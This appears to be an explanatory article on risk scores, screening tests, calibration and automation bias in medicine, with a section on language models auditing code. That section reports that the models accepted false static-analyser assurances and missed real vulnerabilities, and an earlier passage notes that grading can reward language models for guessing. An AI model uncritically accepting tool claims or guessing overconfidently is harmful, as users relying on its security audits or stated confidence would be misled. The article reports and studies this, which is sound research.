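# When automated scores are treated as findings: risk scores and classifier confidence in medicine, criminal justice and lending

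## What a risk score says and what a diagnosis adds

A risk score is a number that ranks people, or estimates their chance of an outcome, based on how similar people fared in past data. Hospitals use risk scores to spot patients who may be developing sepsis, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and lenders use them to decide who gets a loan. Similarly, a classifier sorts people or images into categories and gives a confidence number for each answer, and a face-recognition system computes how alike two faces are. All of these numbers can help someone decide what to examine next, but they cause problems when a doctor, judge or lender treats one as settling the matter. *Overreach* means treating an instrument's output as establishing more than its designers built or validated it to show.

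Medicine has long distinguished fairly clearly between screening and diagnosis. A *screening test* quickly picks out people who need further examination but does not settle whether they have the condition. A *diagnosis* is a clinician's finding about one person, based on a fuller examination that the profession accepts as the reference standard. Wilson and Jungner, whose 1968 report for the World Health Organization (WHO) founded modern screening policy, wrote, "A screening test is not intended to be diagnostic." WHO's *Screening programmes* (2020), a guide for health officials in Europe, repeats the line and compares screening to a sieve that separates people who probably have a condition from people who probably don't.

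The distinction between screening and diagnosis is less clear than these definitions suggest, because the same blood test can be used for both. AFMC's *Chapter 9 Screening*, from a Canadian public health textbook, calls the difference subtle and bases it on the person's risk before the test. People who come for screening have no symptoms and roughly average risk, while people who come for diagnosis have signs that already raise their risk. ScotPHO, Scotland's public health observatory, adds that a diagnostic result is a basis for treatment, while a screening result is a basis for more testing.

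The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire-9) is the most common depression screening tool in primary care. Patients rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so the total runs from 0 to 27. A total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen. The nine items match the nine symptoms of a major depressive episode in the DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, so the total can easily be mistaken for a diagnosis.

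A clinician who follows up a positive screen asks about things that aren't on the form. *The Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) Algorithm for Screening* (He et al., 2020) mentions the full diagnostic criteria, how the patient functions in daily life and in social roles, and what stresses they are under. *Depression prevalence based on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* adds the patient's history and any physical illness that could produce the same symptoms. For example, someone with an underactive thyroid may feel exhausted, slowed down and unable to concentrate, and will truthfully report all three symptoms on the form.

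In research, the reference standard is usually a semistructured interview such as the SCID (Structured Clinical Interview for DSM), in which a trained clinician works through standard questions but can probe further and use judgement. A diagnosis made this way can also be wrong. *Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression* (Levis, Benedetti and Thombs, 2019) cites a study in which 51 people were interviewed twice, about nine days apart on average. The two SCID results agreed at a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the CIDI, a fully scripted interview that a layperson can read aloud, the comparable figure was 0.52. A diagnosis still has an advantage over a risk score, because it rests on more information about the particular patient and somebody has asked whether the symptoms have another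 explanation.

### From a positive result to the chance that it is right

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition who test positive. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition who test negative. Both depend on the *threshold*, the value above which an output counts as positive (or "high risk", or a "match").

Neither figure answers the question that a patient with a positive result will ask, which is how likely the result is to be right. That is the *positive predictive value*: the share of positive results that are correct in a given population. It depends on a further quantity, the *base rate*, meaning how common the condition is among the people tested. Bayes' formula connects them:

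Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the proportion of everyone tested who have the condition and test positive. The denominator is the proportion who test positive, whether or not they have it.

At a base rate of 12.1%, 121 of 1,000 people are depressed. A study by He and colleagues compared the PHQ-9 with semistructured interviews and found a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.86 at the usual threshold of 10.

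- Of the 121 depressed people, 88% score positive, which is about 106. The questionnaire misses the other 15.
- Of the 879 people who are not depressed, 14% score positive anyway, which is about 123.
- In total about 229 people score positive, and 106 of them are depressed. The positive predictive value is 46%.

A test that correctly classifies 88% of people with depression and 86% of people without it is wrong about more than half of the people it flags. People without depression outnumber those with it by about seven to one, so a 14% error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct flags.

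The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the test, the odds of depression are 121 to 879, or about 0.14. A positive result multiplies them by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), here 0.88 ÷ 0.14, or about 6.3. That gives odds of 0.87, which is 46% again. A positive PHQ-9 is therefore evidence of depression, but the probability stays below 50% because the odds were low before the test.

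This also explains why a second examination helps so much. Suppose the 229 people who scored positive now take another test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and its mistakes are unrelated to the questionnaire's. About 95 of the 106 depressed people test positive again, along with only 12 of the 123 others, and the positive predictive value rises to 89%. Most of this improvement depends on the mistakes being unrelated. Giving the same people the PHQ-9 again the next morning would mostly reproduce the same false alarms, because the patient with the thyroid problem would still be tired. *Corroboration* means evidence for the same conclusion that does not derive from the instrument's output, so repeating the instrument does not provide it.

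### What happens when people count positive screens as cases

In *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020) pooled 44 studies, with 9,242 participants, that compared PHQ-9 scores with SCID diagnostic interviews. The share scoring 10 or more on the PHQ-9 was 24.6%, while the share with major depression according to the interview was 12.1%.

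The 12.1% is a pooled estimate that combines the rates of the separate studies, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.6% to 15.2%. Of all 9,242 participants, 1,389 (15.0%) had major depression, but large studies dominate that figure. "About 12%" is a fair summary, although the 15.0% is near the top of the confidence interval.

In the worked example, 22.9% of people score positive at a base rate of 12.1%, and 25.1% would at a base rate of 15%. The 24.6% observed in practice is about what the formula predicts for a questionnaire performing normally. Levis told Psychiatric News that the result hadn't surprised the team, because screening tools are meant to cast a wide net. Researchers often make the mistake of reporting the percentage who screen positive as "depression prevalence".

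The size of the error also varies with the population, which makes it hard to correct. With the accuracy figures from He and colleagues, a population in which 5% are depressed yields 17.7% positive screens, three and a half times too many. One in which 25% are depressed yields 32.5%, only 1.3 times too many. A fivefold difference in depression shrinks to less than a twofold difference in positive screens. And a population with no depression at all would still show 14%. (The overcount disappears only when about 54% of people are depressed, where false alarms and missed cases happen to cancel.)

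Could a higher threshold fix this? Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, enlarged the evidence to 100 studies and 44,503 participants, and reported accuracy at every threshold from 5 to 15. Their estimates at the usual threshold are a little lower than those of He and colleagues, 0.85 for both sensitivity and specificity. Applying their figures for semistructured interviews to the same 1,000 people, 121 of them depressed, gives this:

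| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Score positive | Depressed among them | Positive predictive value | Depressed people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 532 | 119 | 22% | 2 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 235 | 103 | 44% | 18 |
| 14 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 127 | 74 | 58% | 47 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 98 | 63 | 64% | 58 |

In the row for 14, 127 people score positive and 121 are depressed, so the total is nearly right. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Levis and colleagues found that a cutoff of 14 gave one of the closest estimates of the interview-based prevalence. But 53 of the 127 people are not depressed, and 47 depressed people are missed. The total is close because these two kinds of error nearly cancel. Even the total is unreliable for any single study. The gap from the interview figure averaged 4.8 percentage points, and the expected range for a new study was from 13.6 points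 too low to 14.5 too high.

The PHQ-9 also has a scoring method called the "diagnostic algorithm". It requires scores of 2 or more on at least five items, including depressed mood or loss of pleasure, a rule modeled on the DSM's. He et al. estimated its sensitivity at 0.57 and its specificity at 0.95. Among the same 1,000 people, it would produce about 113 positives, 69 of them depressed, so nearly four in ten of those who test positive would not have the diagnosis.

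Mathematics alone can't determine the right threshold. Negeri and colleagues chose 10 as a reference point because it gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, but they say there is no clinical reason to prefer a threshold on that ground. A clinic with plenty of interviewers might accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer people, while one with a six-month waiting list might not. National bodies disagree about depression screening in the same way. According to Levis and colleagues, as of 2019 American guidance recommended it in primary care, while Canadian and British guidance advised against doing it routinely, citing a lack of trial evidence for benefit and the consequences of false positives.

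All of this assumes that accuracy figures from one group of people carry over to another, and often they don't. A questionnaire's measured accuracy depends partly on the type of interview it is checked against. Negeri and colleagues found a sensitivity of 0.85 against semistructured interviews but 0.64 against fully scripted ones, for the same questionnaire at the same threshold. Accuracy also depends on the population. In *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025) used PHQ-9 answers from NHANES, a national health survey in the United States. Of 8,301 adults with complete answers, 788 (9.5%) scored 10 or more. If specificity were 0.85 in the general population, around 15% of people would score positive even if nobody were depressed. Only 9.5% did, so that figure can't hold there, and Köse and colleagues estimate that specificity is higher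 in the survey than in the diagnostic studies.

They then tried to estimate true prevalence from the positive screens, using a statistical model that treated sensitivity, specificity and prevalence as uncertain. With almost no prior assumption about prevalence, a threshold of 5 gave an estimate of 16.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 87.8%, which is so wide that it is almost uninformative. A threshold of 13 gave 3.9%, with an interval from 0.2% to 12.7%. Stronger assumptions narrowed the intervals, but considerable uncertainty remained despite thousands of completed questionnaires, because the questionnaire's accuracy in the people who filled it in was unknown.

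### Where a classifier's confidence comes from

A PHQ-9 score of 12 does not look like a probability, but many newer tools print a figure such as 0.92 or 92%, which readers may take as the chance that the tool is right. That reading is accurate only if the tool is well *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities closely match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the people to whom a well-calibrated tool gives a risk of 20% will have the outcome.

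A common way to check predicted probabilities is to sort them into bands (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), compare the average prediction in each band with the share of cases in which the outcome occurred, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases. To do this, a developer has to find out what happened to the people the tool scored.

Calibration is separate from the ability to tell higher-risk people from lower-risk people. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated tool would leave its ranking of people unchanged but make the probabilities too low. A tool that assigned 12.1% to each of the 1,000 people in the example would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish between any of them.

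A typical neural-network classifier computes a raw score for each possible category, then converts these scores into confidences, which are positive numbers that add up to 1. The usual conversion, the softmax, raises the constant e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling the raw scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top category's confidence from 67% to 87%, but the classifier still picks the same category and is no more likely to be right. The confidences look like probabilities because they add up to 1, but they don't necessarily match how often each category is correct.

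A classifier's confidence can fail to match its accuracy for several reasons. During training, developers adjust the network to put as much probability as possible on the correct category of each example. Once it classifies nearly all of those examples correctly, the remaining way to improve on that measure is to push the raw scores further apart, which raises confidence without necessarily improving accuracy on new cases. The probabilities must also add up to 1 across the available categories, so a classifier whose only categories are "pneumonia" and "healthy" will divide its confidence between them even when the image shows a broken rib.

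A classifier's score also depends on the base rate in its training data. Suppose developers train a classifier on scans of which half show a disease, and it is well calibrated on such scans. It gives one scan an 80% chance of disease, which is odds of 4 to 1. If a hospital uses it where only 5% of scans show the disease, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. The same evidence then supports odds of 4 to 19, or about a 17% chance, but the screen still shows 80%.

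Engineers can correct some of this. One simple method divides all the raw scores by a single constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on cases the classifier did not train on. This doesn't change the ranking of the categories. The correction works only for people who resemble those cases, so a hospital with different patients has to check again.

Language models make the question harder because their "confidence" can mean two different things. The first is the probability that the model assigns, using the same softmax, to each possible next fragment of text. This probability is about wording, so a correct answer with five natural phrasings may have its probability split five ways, and a popular misconception may get a high probability because many people have written it down. The second is the figure the model generates when a user asks how sure it is. "I'm 90% sure" is also generated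 text, and it need not match the internal probabilities or the model's record of right and wrong answers. Training can make the problem worse. If developers give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing never lowers the grade, so training the model towards higher grades does not discourage it. The percentage is of very little use until someone has measured, for that model and that kind of question, whether nine out of ten "90%" answers are right.

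(Face recognition is a case apart, because its *similarity score* measures how alike two images are to an algorithm and is not the probability that they show the same person.)

### From a group rate to one person

Even a perfectly calibrated risk score falls short of a diagnosis. Suppose a patient called Anna scores 12 on the PHQ-9. What is the chance that she is depressed?

The 44% in the table above is the positive predictive value for everyone who scores 10 or more, including people who score 25. The figures from Negeri and colleagues imply that about 8% of depressed people and about 3% of other people score exactly 12, as Anna did. Among the 1,000, that is roughly 10 depressed people and 26 others, which puts her chance of depression nearer 27%. This is a loose estimate, since it rests on small differences between rounded figures. However, Anna is in primary care, where Levis and colleagues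 found the questionnaire more accurate and put the positive predictive value at 52%. Her chance may also be different if she is under 60, recently bereaved or a nurse on night shifts.

Each of these rates can be correct for its own group, and Anna belongs to all the groups at once. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem. The standard advice is to use the narrowest group with decent data, which is sensible but doesn't give a single answer. Narrowing the group far enough leaves only Anna in it, with no data. Even if researchers tested a million more people and measured the 44% to two decimal places, they would be just as unsure about Anna.

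A group rate gives some information about an individual. Some people conclude that it gives none, but there are good arguments against that view, and I think most statisticians would object to it.

One reason to use the group rate is that it reduces error. Suppose a doctor must state a probability of depression for each of many patients, and the penalty is the squared gap between that probability and the truth (1 for depressed, 0 for not). If a share p of the patients are depressed and the doctor can't tell them apart, stating q for each gives an average penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. A doctor who ignores the group rate and follows an unfounded hunch will do worse over time.

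There may also be no purely individual evidence to use instead. A psychiatrist trusts certain signs in an interview because of how earlier patients with those signs turned out, and trust in the SCID rests on its track record, including the kappa of 0.74. Someone who rejects the group rate for high scorers usually ends up relying on a vaguer group, such as the patients a doctor happens to remember.

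The arguments on the other side are strongest when the rate is used to justify doing something to a person. In a stock example from legal theory, a stadium holds 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. The organisers pick one spectator at random and sue him for the price of a ticket. The chance that he sneaked in is 50.1%, and the civil standard of proof is only "more likely than not", yet hardly anyone thinks he should lose. One popular explanation is that the figure would have been the same whether or not he paid, whereas a torn ticket stub or a witness at the fence would be connected to what he did.

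By that test, risk scores differ a good deal. Anna's PHQ-9 total comes from her own answers and would probably have been lower if she were well. A score computed from her age, postcode and sex would have been the same either way. Both scores may be well calibrated, but there is much more reason to treat the PHQ-9 total as evidence about her.

Whether better evidence is available seems to matter most in practice. A clinician can interview Anna, and 27% or 44% is ample reason to do so. Cancer screening is a harder case. According to estimates for the United Kingdom quoted by WHO, for every 1,000 women aged 50 to 70 invited to breast screening every three years, screening saves 4 lives, and 13 women are diagnosed with a cancer that would never have harmed them. Doctors know this rate for the group but have no further examination that would identify the 13, so they must offer treatment to every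 woman diagnosed. Acting on a group rate is defensible in that situation, but much less so when a clinician could have interviewed the patient and did not.

### Three forms of overreach

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output and give too little weight to other information. It can lead people to act on a false alarm or to miss a problem because no alarm sounded. Experimenters have measured how often both errors happen.

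Automation bias describes the person who uses an output, while overreach describes the claim they make with it. Even someone who has thought carefully for a long time can overreach. Overreach takes three forms, which need different remedies.

People sometimes treat a probability as a fact. A nurse writes "depressed" in Anna's record because Anna scored 12, and the next doctor reads the word without the score, so the uncertainty is lost. Better calibration doesn't prevent this, because someone can still record a perfectly calibrated 44% as a yes. Keeping the score and its positive predictive value in the record would help, and so would a diagnostic interview.

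People also misread a group rate as a personal trait. "44% of people with scores like this are depressed" becomes "Anna is 44% depressed" or "Anna is a high-risk person", as if the risk were a property of hers like her height. That can't be right because, as the table shows, her "risk" changes with the threshold or the comparison group even when nothing about Anna has changed. The remedy is to say which group the rate describes and to weigh it against what is known about Anna herself.

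Finally, people use an output for a purpose it was not built for. An instrument's *intended use* is the purpose, population and decision for which its designer built and tested it. When researchers count positive PHQ-9 screens as cases of depression, for example, every individual score may be accurate and honestly reported, but the published prevalence is still double the true figure. A new use isn't necessarily a bad one. Levis told Psychiatric News that the PHQ-9 is good for monitoring a patient's symptoms, which is different from screening. But each use needs its own evidence, because high accuracy in one use doesn't establish accuracy in another.

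This last form can occur in medical examinations for job applicants. WHO notes that these examinations commonly include blood pressure, although there are no standard criteria for what reading makes a person unfit to work. Employers can then reject an applicant because of a measurement that doctors use to find people who would benefit from treatment. WHO adds that being out of work can damage health too.

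## Experiments on how far people follow automated advice

Automation bias became a research subject in aviation. By the 1990s, computers on airliners were monitoring engines, fuel and navigation and recommending actions to the crew. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used flight simulators to test how people handled those recommendations. They distinguished two errors. A *commission error* is following a wrong instruction from the machine, without checking it or despite contradictory information. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

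### In the flight simulator

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to stay lined up with a moving target. Meanwhile, they had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker on the map, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

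Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen every time. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

The aid still improved performance overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 without it. On the 88 events where it worked properly, it added about 11 correct responses. On the 12 where it failed, it cost about 6. If the students' behaviour had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped being worthwhile once it failed on about one event in five. (In practice people would probably start to distrust an aid that failed so often.)

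In a further experiment with 144 students, some flew alone and others in pairs, with a co-pilot who shared the monitoring. On average they followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than individuals. Mosier and colleagues also tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised displays. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there. So a user's claim to have checked the machine's output is weak evidence that they did.

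### Following advice and misjudging evidence

People follow advice when they move their answer towards it, and they misjudge evidence when they think it is stronger or weaker than it is. Either can happen without the other. A doctor may follow a tool because they know it is right 95% of the time, and still be wrong about a particular patient. Someone who follows automated advice without looking at a gauge hasn't compared the two.

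The students in the simulator underestimated the aid's accuracy. When asked afterwards how often it was right, they said about 82% of the time on average, when the true figure was 94%. Yet they followed it even when it contradicted the gauges, which they knew were perfect.

The students may have seen the gauges but trusted the computer more, or they may not have looked at the gauges. To test whether students generally trust computers more, Skitka gave 70 others a written scenario in which a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing, and the pilot must turn one off. Each student made this choice 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. Skitka scored each choice +1 for siding with the computer and −1 for siding with the gauges. A general preference for computers would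 have pushed the average well above zero, but it was 0.01. Students mostly chose whichever source had the higher stated reliability. In a similar scenario about a car, 69 others averaged −0.01.

Skitka concludes that commission errors in the simulator came mainly from not checking. That seems right but incomplete, because comparing two percentages on paper is much easier than working out a tool's reliability while flying a plane. The averages also hide differences between people. In the aircraft scenario, some students consistently leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

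When the advice is a number, researchers can measure how far people follow it. The *weight of advice* is the distance a person moves from their first estimate, divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 40%, sees a machine estimate of 20% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Whether that is too much depends on how accurate each source is. If neither tends to err in one direction, and their errors are unrelated, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is:

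Best weight = variance of the person's errors ÷ (variance of the person's errors + variance of the machine's errors)

If the person and the machine are equally accurate, the best weight for the machine's advice is 0.5. If the machine's typical error is half the person's, the variances are in a ratio of 1 to 4 and the best weight is 0.8, so 0.5 would be too low. Showing that people misjudged the evidence therefore requires information about accuracy as well as how far they moved toward the advice.

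### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The most widely quoted figure on automation bias is that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. It comes from *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review focused on healthcare. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives the details. The search started from 13,821 papers and ended with 74 studies, but the 26% figure pools only four of them. In three, doctors read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated or handwritten drug orders, a rather different task.

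In the groups with faulty computer output, 231 of 427 decisions (54%) matched the computer's error, compared with 172 of 407 (42%) in the comparison groups. The pooled ratio is 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). By that estimate, only about a fifth of the errors made with the computer's output were due to it. The rest would have happened anyway, perhaps because many of the recordings that mislead a computer are also hard for doctors.

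Another method is to record each person's answer before and after the advice and count switches from right to wrong. Goddard found four studies that did this, with rates from 6% to 11% of cases. Often the advice corrected more answers than it made wrong. In one study, 6% of cases went from right to wrong and 12% from wrong to right. In another, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, although 7% of answers changed for the worse. Both methods measure how often people follow advice, but they don't show whether the doctors overrated the system, and few of the studies reported how reliable the system was.

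In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to pathology. They asked 28 experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts judged the same images again, this time with an estimate from a working AI model. Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgements, experts switched to the model's side of this threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The right-to-wrong changes made up 7% of all assisted judgements.

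That 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the model was right, so the rate among judgements with wrong advice must be higher. But no group repeated the task without AI, and pathologists vary a good deal on it, so some of the 38 might have changed their answer anyway.

The model also made the estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the experts' typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. In a statistical model of their final answers, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as moderate *anchoring*, meaning a pull towards a number people have seen. But they note that a weight of about half is generally a rational use of good, independent advice, so 0.44 alone doesn't show misjudgement. A further analysis provides better evidence of it, because the experts moved towards the model's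 estimate even when it was poor, although they moved less.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect with mammograms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

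| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists relied very heavily on the tool's suggestions, but it is less clear that they misjudged the evidence they had. Someone who has seen a tool give ten right answers out of ten, and knows nothing else about it, could reasonably expect it to be right around 90% of the time. The tool was then right only 70% of the time. Its error rate of 12 in 40 may also differ from that of a real product, so these figures can't be applied directly to clinics.

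Doctors also accept wrong readings in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms on which the computer had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Language models could make the problem worse because they give reasons in fluent, confident prose. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. It is still unknown whether fluent wording itself makes doctors more likely to follow the advice, and *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies no study that tested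 this directly.

### Advice given too little weight

Psychologists who study advice usually find that people follow it too little. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's estimate, when moving halfway would often serve them better. With advice from algorithms, people moved about 45% of the way in one experiment, and general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved 54% of the way in another. People in these experiments seem to use machine advice somewhat more than human advice, but they don't simply adopt it.

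Agarwal and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to read chest X-rays and state probabilities of disease, sometimes with an AI's predicted probabilities and sometimes without. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the two readings as independent, although both came from the same image, so agreement between them was weaker evidence than it seemed. Unlike most of the experiments above, this one measured how people misjudged evidence, because the researchers could compare the stated probabilities with what the evidence supported.

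Disagreement with machines is also common in older diagnostic studies. In *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems*, Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of doctors who used machine learning software for medical images. In 27 of the studies, they could compare the doctor using the software with the software alone. Doctors overrode at least some of the software's recommendations in 26 of these, and the remaining case was unclear. Adding the doctor raised 45 of 75 performance figures and lowered 25.

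So in a third of these comparisons, the software alone scored better than the software and doctor together. This is only rough evidence that doctors neglected the software's advice. Many of the figures were sensitivities and specificities, and a doctor who dismisses more alarms will usually lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The typical study had four doctors, and only three of the 75 comparisons reported statistical significance. In the six studies that Vasey and colleagues considered representative of real clinics, 16 of 20 results showed no difference between doctors with and without the software.

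*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments in which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a numeric prediction to help them make decisions about teachers. Some participants were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the experiments, and in the third, whose participants were civil servants, they were less likely to. The experiments only compared the two groups, so both could still have relied too much on the prediction.

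Radiologists in the mammography experiment also neglected some correct advice, giving a wrong rating about a fifth of the time even when the tool's suggestion was right. The rates in the table imply that inexperienced readers got about 62% of the last 40 mammograms right, whereas copying every suggestion would have given them 70%. They followed too many wrong suggestions and too few right ones, and their main difficulty was telling the two apart.

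### Why the results differ

One likely reason is how hard the output is to check. In the simulator, people could have caught a wrong instruction by glancing at the gauge, but a radiologist who doubts a suggested rating can only look again at the same ambiguous image. Goddard cites a study of computer-aided detection that found no automation bias, mostly because the software's false marks were easy to spot, as they looked unlike the mistakes people make. Lyell, Coiera and their colleagues have argued that the effort of verifying an output could explain why automation bias also appears when people have only one task to do. However, task complexity is hard to compare across studies because some researchers define it by mental effort and others by how many people get the task right.

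In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues varied the complexity of the task. Participants prescribed drugs with software that sometimes gave wrong alerts or failed to give one. Correct alerts sharply reduced errors, while wrong or missing alerts led to both commission and omission errors. Neither task complexity nor interruptions affected the bias. In a later analysis of data from the experiment, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that participants did less to check that a prescription was safe with the software than without it, and that those who checked less made more errors when the software was wrong.

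The evidence on workload is mixed. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathologists a 10-second countdown on half of the images. With the countdown, the weight they gave the AI's advice rose from 0.41 to 0.48, but right-to-wrong switches stayed at 19 out of 280. The average error in those switches rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. In the prescribing experiment, the people who made omission errors experienced lower mental load than the others. Perhaps their load was low because they weren't checking, in which case more time would not have helped much.

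Experts generally follow automated advice less than novices do. In the pathology experiment, more experienced experts gave the AI less weight, as did those who were more confident in their unaided answers. Novices may be right to follow advice more, since by the formula above, people whose own errors are larger should give it more weight. Vasey and colleagues found that software improved the performance of junior doctors more often than that of senior ones. Following the software more does harm when it is wrong and the novice can't tell. Experience with the tool itself can have the opposite effect to expertise. In one study Goddard cites, people monitored a familiar system less carefully.

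Who people think is responsible also matters. Skitka's students made more errors of both kinds if they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map. Pilots who felt personally accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. But Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they tried to create that feeling by making pilots answerable for their performance. Goddard lists two other studies in which such pressure did work. Which errors people expect to be blamed for probably matters too. A doctor who expects criticism for ignoring a correct alarm, but not for obeying a false one, has a reason to obey even when she doubts the alarm. If she obeys for that reason, she hasn't misjudged the advice, and better information about the tool's accuracy would not necessarily change her decision.

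### Language models as readers of a tool's output

Language models also receive automated advice. Software companies use them to review code for security flaws, and often give them notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether language models defer to such notes. They used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable version and its repair, and ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four vendors.

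Liu and Gao changed only the notes accompanying the code. Suppose a function copies data into memory without first checking that it fits, and the repair adds the check. A *false assurance* is a note on the vulnerable version claiming that the check is there, and a *false alarm* is a note on the repaired version claiming that it is missing. The model is given the whole function, so it can check whether either note is true. Liu and Gao compared these notes with true ones about the same operations to separate the effect of a false claim from the effect of having a note at all.

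False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for the first model tested, and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because they led the model to search for the supposedly missing check and find it. In their written answers, models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances. Liu and Gao also calculated how much further assurances moved verdicts toward their claim than alarms did. In a repeat with seven new models, the difference averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). Its size depends partly on how often a model calls functions vulnerable without an alarm, since an alarm can barely increase that rate if it is already near 100%.

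Like most of the experiments with people, this one measures whether advice is followed. The written answers give some evidence about why, suggesting that models check alarms and accept assurances. This may be partly because alarms are easier to refute. A model can disprove the claim that a check is missing by finding it, but to disprove an assurance it has to establish that the check isn't anywhere it needs to be. True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

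Language models therefore share one weakness with people, accepting a tool's output when they could check it, but the pattern is different. The students in Skitka's study followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions and missed about 40% of the unannounced events, so they were worse at resisting false prompts than at noticing silent failures. The comparison is loose because silence from a monitoring aid is a weaker signal than a note stating that a check exists.

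Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. The best instructions worked on the first sample of code but failed on a new one. Liu and Gao had more success when they asked the model to check each note against the code in a separate step, then showed it which notes had failed before it gave a verdict. Under false assurances, this raised accuracy by 12 points for one model on 300 new pairs. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

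## Prenatal DNA screening read as diagnosis

Prenatal DNA screening, also called non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT) or cell-free DNA screening, is a blood test that estimates the chance that a fetus has certain genetic conditions. A pregnant woman can take it from about the tenth week. Laboratories have sold the test since 2011, and some doctors and patients have treated its results as diagnoses. To confirm a positive result, a doctor usually has to take cells from inside the womb, which carries a small risk of miscarriage.

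### How the test works

During pregnancy, some of the small DNA fragments circulating in the mother's blood come from the placenta, which usually has the same chromosomes as the fetus, and the rest are her own. The placental share, or "fetal fraction", is often around 10%.

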